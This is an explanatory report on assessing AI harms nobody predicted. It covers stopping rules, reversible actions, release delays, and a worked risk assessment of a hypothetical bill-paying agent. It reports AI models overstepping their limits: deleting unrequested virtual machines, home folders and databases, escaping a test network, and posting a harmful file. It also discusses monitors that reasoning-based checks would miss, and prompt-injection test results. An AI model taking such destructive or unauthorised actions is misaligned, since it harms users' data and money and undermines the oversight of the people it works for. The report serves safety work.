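Most controls target a particular harm, so they work only if someone has thought of it. A stopping rule, such as "Stop after any serious injury that we cannot explain within a day", can cover injuries that nobody predicted. Before release, the team decides what kind of event will halt the product, who can give the order and how to restore the previous version. Deciding early also protects the decision from pressure after an incident, when managers may argue, as Cruise's did, that the overall record is good.

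Both testing organisations stopped tests quickly once they knew of a problem. Anthropic halted all its security tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. AISI paused its most dangerous tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Stating the conditions for restarting makes it harder for a pause to end just because people are impatient.

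Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January, and the halt came about six months later, on 23 July. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the problem. A stopping rule therefore depends on monitoring that detects incidents promptly. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Another kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

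Reversible actions limit the damage from harms that nobody listed. An assistant might save a message as a draft instead of sending it, or archive a file instead of deleting it. Assessors then don't have to predict which message or file will be a mistake, but somebody still has to notice the mistake in time, and some effects spread too fast for that. In one of the 2026 incidents, a model put a harmful file online, and 15 outside systems ran it in the roughly one hour before it was removed. Removing the file did not undo its effects on those systems.

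### Whether to wait

Some people argue that a company should delay releasing a system if it could cause an irreversible harm that nobody has listed. The company can release a delayed product later, but it cannot reverse a death or recall a dangerous model that strangers have copied. The consequences of a mistake can last for decades. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and scientists expect the layer over Antarctica to recover only around the 2060s.

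The opposing argument is that some harms can be discovered only through real use, so delaying release delays their discovery as well as the system's benefits. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, takes a moderate version of this position in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It considers pre-release tests necessary but wants the emphasis to shift towards staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

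The disagreement depends largely on what people would learn while they wait. Suppose that a product has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000 units, an expected loss of 10 units, and that a three-month delay would lose 3 units of benefit. If three more months of testing would reveal the danger half the time, the delay would prevent a loss of 5 units on average and be worthwhile. If testing would reveal it only a tenth of the time, the delay would prevent a loss of only 1 unit on average and not be worthwhile. These figures are invented, and nobody can know the probability of an unlisted harm. But the comparison shows why a company asking for more time should be able to explain how it will use that time, such as by running a longer trial or waiting for an outside review.

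When the possible loss is large enough, even a small chance of discovering the danger justifies a delay. With a loss of 100,000 units, a delay that reveals the danger a tenth of the time saves 100 units on average. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for systems that can act widely and irreversibly. An assessor can identify these systems by what they can reach and change, without naming the harm in advance.

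OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 text model in 2019 because it did not know what would happen if anyone could generate text on demand. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi observes that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but calls the concern reasonable at the time. A precaution, like insurance, can be sensible even if the feared event never happens. Anthropic, by contrast, at first kept Claude Mythos from the public because of a listed harm. It already knew that the model could find serious flaws in widely used software.

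A company can also combine waiting with learning from use by releasing a system without the abilities that could do permanent damage, then adding them one at a time as evidence accumulates. This works only if the restrictions hold. Anthropic thought it had given its models access only to an imitation network, and found out otherwise only by searching 141,006 records.

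## A worked assessment: an AI agent that pays bills

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, are starting to get access to users' money, though a cautious developer might add this ability late. PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026) describes an agent from the finance app Rocket Money that texts customers when it finds a way to save money and then acts on it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a business account that lets agents move money under set permissions.

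### Agents that damaged users' files

When Anthropic applied its list of harms to models that operate a computer, it singled out financial software and banking platforms, where unauthorised automation could help people commit fraud. It set stricter thresholds for acting against misuse and used software that summarises usage records, so that staff can spot harm without reading private sessions. That analysis mostly concerns people who misuse an agent, but an agent can also harm a user who gave it an honest instruction. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, for an early agent that used websites, lists mistakes that are "challenging to reverse" as a risk.

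In July 2026 several developers lost files because of such mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had disclosed that the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. It tended to treat an action as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited it. In one case at OpenAI, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it cleaned up three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI advised people to supervise the model when it worked as a coding agent.

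Soon after the release, the investor Matt Shumer reported losing almost all the files on a Mac, and another user's screenshot showed that the model had cleared database tables, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who had investigated "a handful of reports". Most involved users who had given the coding tool full access to their computers, without isolation or automatic review. The model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

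The Decoder reports that OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare but accepted that they should not happen even in this mode. OpenAI did not say how many tasks the handful came from, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The hazard extends beyond one model and one developer. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a forum user describes losing 700 GB to an earlier OpenAI model, and Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

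OpenAI had therefore listed the hazard, but for users in full-access mode the main remaining control was advice to supervise the tool, the kind of control that ISO 14971 ranks last. According to Renascence, OpenAI later changed the tool so that a deletion command checks its target first, which works even when nobody is supervising.

### What to list

The cases in earlier sections, together with these deletions, support eleven items for every entry in an assessment:

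| Item | Case that supports it |
|---|---|
| Hazard and cause | Cruise's car pulled over because its software had misjudged where it hit the pedestrian |
| Who is harmed | The Dutch benefits affair harmed children, who had never applied for anything |
| Kind of harm | OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure flattery or its psychological effects |
| Severity for the worst-placed user | A Dutch repayment demand that a rich family could meet from savings could ruin a poor one |
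| Likelihood and its evidence | Canada's benefits department reported 90% accuracy, which did not show how many people lost money |
| Exposure | A fault that was very rare for one Cruise car could recur every year or two across the fleet |
| Duration and reversibility | GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files permanently instead of moving them to the bin |
| How the harm would be noticed | Two organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing |
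| Control | Pulling over, a safety measure, caused the worst of the Cruise pedestrian's ordeal |
| Residual risk | Canada's questionnaire deducts points for controls that may not address the main risk |
| Owner | Anthropic and a partner shared the security tests, and neither knew that the internet connection was open |

The last item is easy to leave vague. One name per entry is enough for a short assessment, but Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a matrix showing how much responsibility each group, from senior managers to affected communities, has at each stage of a system's life. They tried their wider framework on a tool that tags business documents and on one that allocates housing assistance, and regard the results as early evidence that it works.

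### The imagined agent

Suppose a European company wants to release an agent to 100,000 users. The agent reads bills in the user's email, decides what is due and pays it from the user's bank account. It makes five payments per user each month, or 500,000 in total, each of up to €200 and without asking the user. It also answers questions about the user's finances. The agent, its error rates and its assessors are invented, and every figure below without a named source is either invented or calculated from invented figures.

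The assessors define the severity of a harm by its consequences. A minor harm is one the user can fix within a day. A major harm leaves someone unable to pay for essentials or pushes them into debt. A critical harm does lasting damage, such as the loss of a home, and a fatal harm causes a death.

| Hazard and cause | Who is harmed | Kind of harm | Severity for the worst-placed user |
|---|---|---|---|
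| Payment to the wrong person, because the agent confuses two payees or misreads an account number | The user, and whoever is still waiting for the money | Financial | Major: the €200 was for food until payday |
| Fraud through a forged invoice that imitates a real supplier's | The user, and the supplier whose name the criminal used | Financial, with some distress | Major: the money is gone and the real bill is still due |
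| Bad reassurance, because the agent tells a user distressed by debt that everything is fine | The user and close relatives | Psychological, then financial | Fatal: suicide |
| Missed heating or medicine bill, because the agent files it as advertising | Anyone in the household, including people who never agreed to use the agent | Physical | Fatal: a frail relative goes without heat or medicine |
| False assumption that banks will keep accepting the agent's payments | Every user at a bank that refuses | Financial and physical | Fatal, for the same reason as a missed bill |

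The next items concern how often each harm might happen and whether anyone would know:

| Hazard | Likelihood and its evidence | Exposure | Duration and reversibility | How the harm would be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | 1 in 10,000 payments; a guess, but testable on old bills | 500,000 payments a month | Days to months; depends on the recipient or the bank returning the money | The user checks the account, or the unpaid payee complains |
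| Forged invoice | Unknown; published tests cover only part of it | All 100,000 users, if a criminal has their addresses | Often permanent | The real supplier sends a reminder |
| Bad reassurance | Unknown; figures for general chatbots are a weak guide | 2,000 users in serious debt | Debts grow for months; a death is irreversible | Perhaps never |
| Missed essential bill | 1 in 10,000 such bills; no evidence yet | 100,000 such bills a month | Days or weeks; illness may be permanent | The supplier sends a reminder, which the agent may also misfile |
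| Refusal by banks | Unknown; four large US banks restrict outside agents | 20,000 users at one bank | Until the users pay by other means | Payments fail at once |

### Fifty wrong payments a month

If one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, the agent makes 50 such errors a month. They cost at most €10,000 in total, which the company could refund. But if one user in ten has less than €200 to spare before payday, about five of the 50 will be unable to buy food or will have another payment bounce. The total does not reflect the harm to those five people, so the assessor rates severity for the worst-placed user.

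The total also holds only if errors are scattered, but a faulty update could misdirect every payment. The agent makes about 16,700 payments a day, each limited to €200, so such an update could cost up to €3.3 million in one day. Because the €200 limit doesn't restrict the number of payments, the company also needs a daily limit for each user.

One in 10,000 is itself an optimistic guess. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. Tenten reports that the rate of unintended behaviour in OpenAI's computer-use safety test was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% (240 in 10,000) for Astra. The test does not measure ordinary bill-paying, so neither rate applies directly, but the company cannot assume a rate so much lower without testing its own product.

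A month's pilot with 1,000 users would produce 5,000 payments. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the pilot shows no wrong payment is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%.

The pilot is therefore likely to have no errors even though the product would make 50 a month at full scale. By the 3/n rule for trials without incidents, a clean pilot is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 in 5,000. Among 100,000 users, that would mean up to 300 wrong payments a month, totalling €60,000.

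The company can test this hazard without moving any money. It can give the agent 300,000 old bills whose correct payee and amount it knows, and check the payments the agent would have made against the correct ones. A run with no errors would put the upper bound at 1 in 100,000, or five wrong payments a month. The company cannot learn from old bills how the agent handles a new invoice format or a new kind of fraud, so the pilot is still necessary, but it should not be the only evidence.

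### Forged invoices

Developers now publish results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model in a web page, email or document. The Decoder reports that such attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios tested. In a more general test that allowed attackers 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the previous Opus model. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra.

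These are large improvements, but they may not help much with a forged invoice. A criminal can copy a real energy company's bill and change only the account number. The document contains no hidden instruction, so an agent that resists every prompt injection may still pay it. Even for injections, 129 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%, if the test scenarios resemble what criminals will try.

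The danger also grows with the number of users, because a criminal who finds a forgery that works can send it to everyone. If the agent accepts the forgery for 1% of 100,000 users, the criminal collects up to €200,000 in a day.

The obvious control is to ask the user before paying anyone new or anyone whose bank details have changed. If 5% of payments fall into this group, each user gets one question every four months, which is a small burden. However, the company should not rely on the model to ask. In OpenAI's tests of whether models sought confirmation for financial transactions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. If 0.98 means that the model failed to ask in 2% of cases, and the same rate held here, the agent would make 500 of these payments a month without approval. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) argues that software outside the model has to enforce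 permissions and approvals. In the imagined product, the payment system would reject any payee that the user had not approved.

Some users will approve a forged invoice because it looks genuine and they trust the agent that presented it. The company could therefore also pause payments to any new account once 20 users have paid it within a day, which would limit the loss to €4,000 per account.

### Debt, distress and reassurance

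A user who is behind on several payments writes at night that they cannot sleep, and asks whether they will be all right. The agent can see that this week's bills are paid and replies that everything is under control. It has not taken into account a court letter that arrived by post or noticed how frightened the user is.

The closest published figure comes from OpenAI, which had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used software to label the results. OpenAI forecast that 0.02% of replies would break its rules on mental health. At that rate, if 2,000 indebted users each asked the bill-paying agent about their debts twice a month, its 4,000 replies would include less than one bad reply a month on average.

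That estimate is probably far too low, because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with mental health. If only 1 in 100 replies concerns mental health, 0.02% of all replies is 2% of the relevant ones, and the agent would give 80 bad replies a month. The forecast also counts only replies that break OpenAI's rules, and "everything is under control" might not break them. The assessors therefore record the likelihood as unknown.

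Some evidence suggests that users would believe the agent. Lorica describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could say that they did not know. People with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting ignorance. They were correct about a third as often as people without the advice, and nearly twice as confident. The experiments did not involve debt, but a person who wants good news has even less reason to doubt it.

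The company could show a list of overdue bills with every answer about money, so that users never get reassurance without also seeing what they owe. When a message shows distress, the company could also pass it to trained staff and display contact details for debt advice and a crisis line. Both controls depend on detecting the problem, and the agent has information only about debts that reach the user's email.

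### Missed bills and banks that refuse

Ten missed heating or medicine bills a month are a tiny share of half a million payments, and most would do no harm because suppliers send reminders and pharmacies can often wait for payment. If between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 missed bills leads to a serious injury, 120 missed bills a year would cause between about one injury in 80 years and slightly more than one a year. As in the drug-dose example, testing the model cannot narrow this range.

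The agent also weakens reminders, the usual safeguard against missed bills. A person who forgets a bill sees the reminder, but an agent that misfiled the bill may misfile the reminder too. A simple calendar program, separate from the model, could warn the user if an essential bill is still unpaid five days before it is due.

A fair comparison has to include people's own mistakes. If users who pay by hand forget 1 essential bill in 200, they would miss 500 of the 100,000 bills each month, 50 times as many as the agent. For those users, the agent could prevent far more harm than it causes. Users who already pay by direct debit have little to gain, because the bank collects the money automatically.

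All of this assumes that banks will let the agent pay. Within a week in October 2026, four of the largest US banks adopted the same rule, which lets outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own (PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026)). European banks work under different rules, so this is only indirect evidence about the imagined company's users. If one bank with 20,000 of those users adopted the same rule, up to 20,000 essential bills could go unpaid in a month, 2,000 times the number the agent misses by itself.

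Users would pay most of those bills themselves if the company told them promptly, so a text message on the first day a payment fails is a cheap and effective control. The company should also ask each bank for its policy in writing before the release.

The assessors also do not assume that banks will catch suspicious payments as they do for human customers, so they give no credit for the banks' checks. Two industry leaders quoted by Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer.

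### Ratings and disagreements

The assessors are an engineer, a fraud specialist and a debt adviser. A risk matrix would add little with only five hazards, so they define each rating by the decision it calls for. High means the company should not release the product at the planned scale, Medium means it may do so only under stated conditions, and Low means ordinary monitoring is enough. Each assessor rates the residual risk independently before the group discusses it.

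| Hazard | Inherent risk | Control | Residual risk (engineer / fraud specialist / debt adviser) | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | High | Approval of new payees, a daily limit per user, refunds within one working day | Low / Medium / Medium | Head of payments |
| Forged invoice | High | Approval of new payees and changed details, a pause after 20 first payments to one account | Medium / High / Medium | Head of fraud prevention |
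| Bad reassurance | High | List of overdue bills, referral to trained staff | Low / Medium / High | Head of customer care |
| Missed essential bill | High | Separate calendar with warnings to the user | Medium / Medium / Medium | Head of product |
| Refusal by banks | High | Written policy from each bank, text message on the day a payment fails | Low / Medium / Medium | Head of bank relations |

All five hazards have an inherent risk rating of High, so these ratings do not help the company choose between them. The disagreements about residual risk are more useful.

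The fraud specialist rates forged invoices High because a criminal with 50 bank accounts could collect 20 payments in each and still reach 1,000 victims. The engineer had assumed a single account. The debt adviser rates bad reassurance High because, in the adviser's experience, people in debt stop opening their letters once somebody seems to be dealing with them. The engineer rates it Low because few users are likely to ask such questions, but that is an estimate of exposure and does not address how reassurance affects the people who do ask.

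The assessors follow the Australian rule and record the highest rating, not the average. Two hazards remain High, so the company should not release this version to 100,000 users.

### The decision

The company can still release a narrower product to fewer people. It starts with 1,000 users and makes three changes:

- The agent cannot add a payee or change bank details. The user does both by hand, using contact details from an earlier bill or the supplier's website and not from the new invoice.
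- The agent does not discuss debt or offer reassurance. It reports each payment in fixed wording, lists what is overdue, and gives every user a telephone number for a human adviser.
- Heating and medicine bills stay on direct debit where the user already has one. For other users, the agent sends reminders but does not pay these bills.

With these changes, the fraud specialist and the debt adviser both lower their ratings to Medium for the pilot. The adviser does so on the condition that staff make a monthly phone call to every pilot user with an overdue bill, because otherwise nobody would notice if a user had been falsely reassured.

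With the third change, some users without a direct debit will ignore the reminder and miss a bill that the agent would have paid. The company accepts this for the pilot because it has not measured the agent's error rate on essential bills, and it should revisit the decision after the test on old bills. The pilot will not test the abilities that the company has removed, so restoring any of them requires a new assessment and another small trial.

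Before the launch, the company names one person who can stop the agent without asking anyone's permission. That person must stop it if:

- a payment breaks a spending limit or reaches a payee that the user has not approved
- the pilot produces a second wrong payment
- a user or relative comes to serious harm that may involve the agent and that staff cannot explain within a day
- anybody loses heating or medicine because of a bill that the agent handled

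A single unapproved payment is enough to stop the pilot because the payment system is supposed to make it impossible. Wrong payments to approved payees stop the pilot only when there are two, since the company expects a few. If the true error rate is 1 in 10,000, a pilot of 5,000 payments has a 9% chance of reaching two errors and stopping a product that performs as planned. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, which would mean 500 errors a month at full scale, the rule stops the pilot 96% of the time.

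Stopping the agent could itself cause harm, as pulling over did in the Cruise collision. Users who rely on the agent may not know which bills are due, so the stop procedure has to send each user a list of unpaid bills with dates and account numbers, and staff must phone anyone who does not confirm receipt. The company should rehearse this before the pilot, while no real bills are at stake.

If the pilot ends without a wrong payment, the company widens access to 10,000 users for three months. Those users would make about 150,000 payments. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 15 wrong payments, so the company would almost certainly see a problem of that size. If there were no wrong payments, the upper bound for 100,000 users would fall from 300 wrong payments a month to 10.
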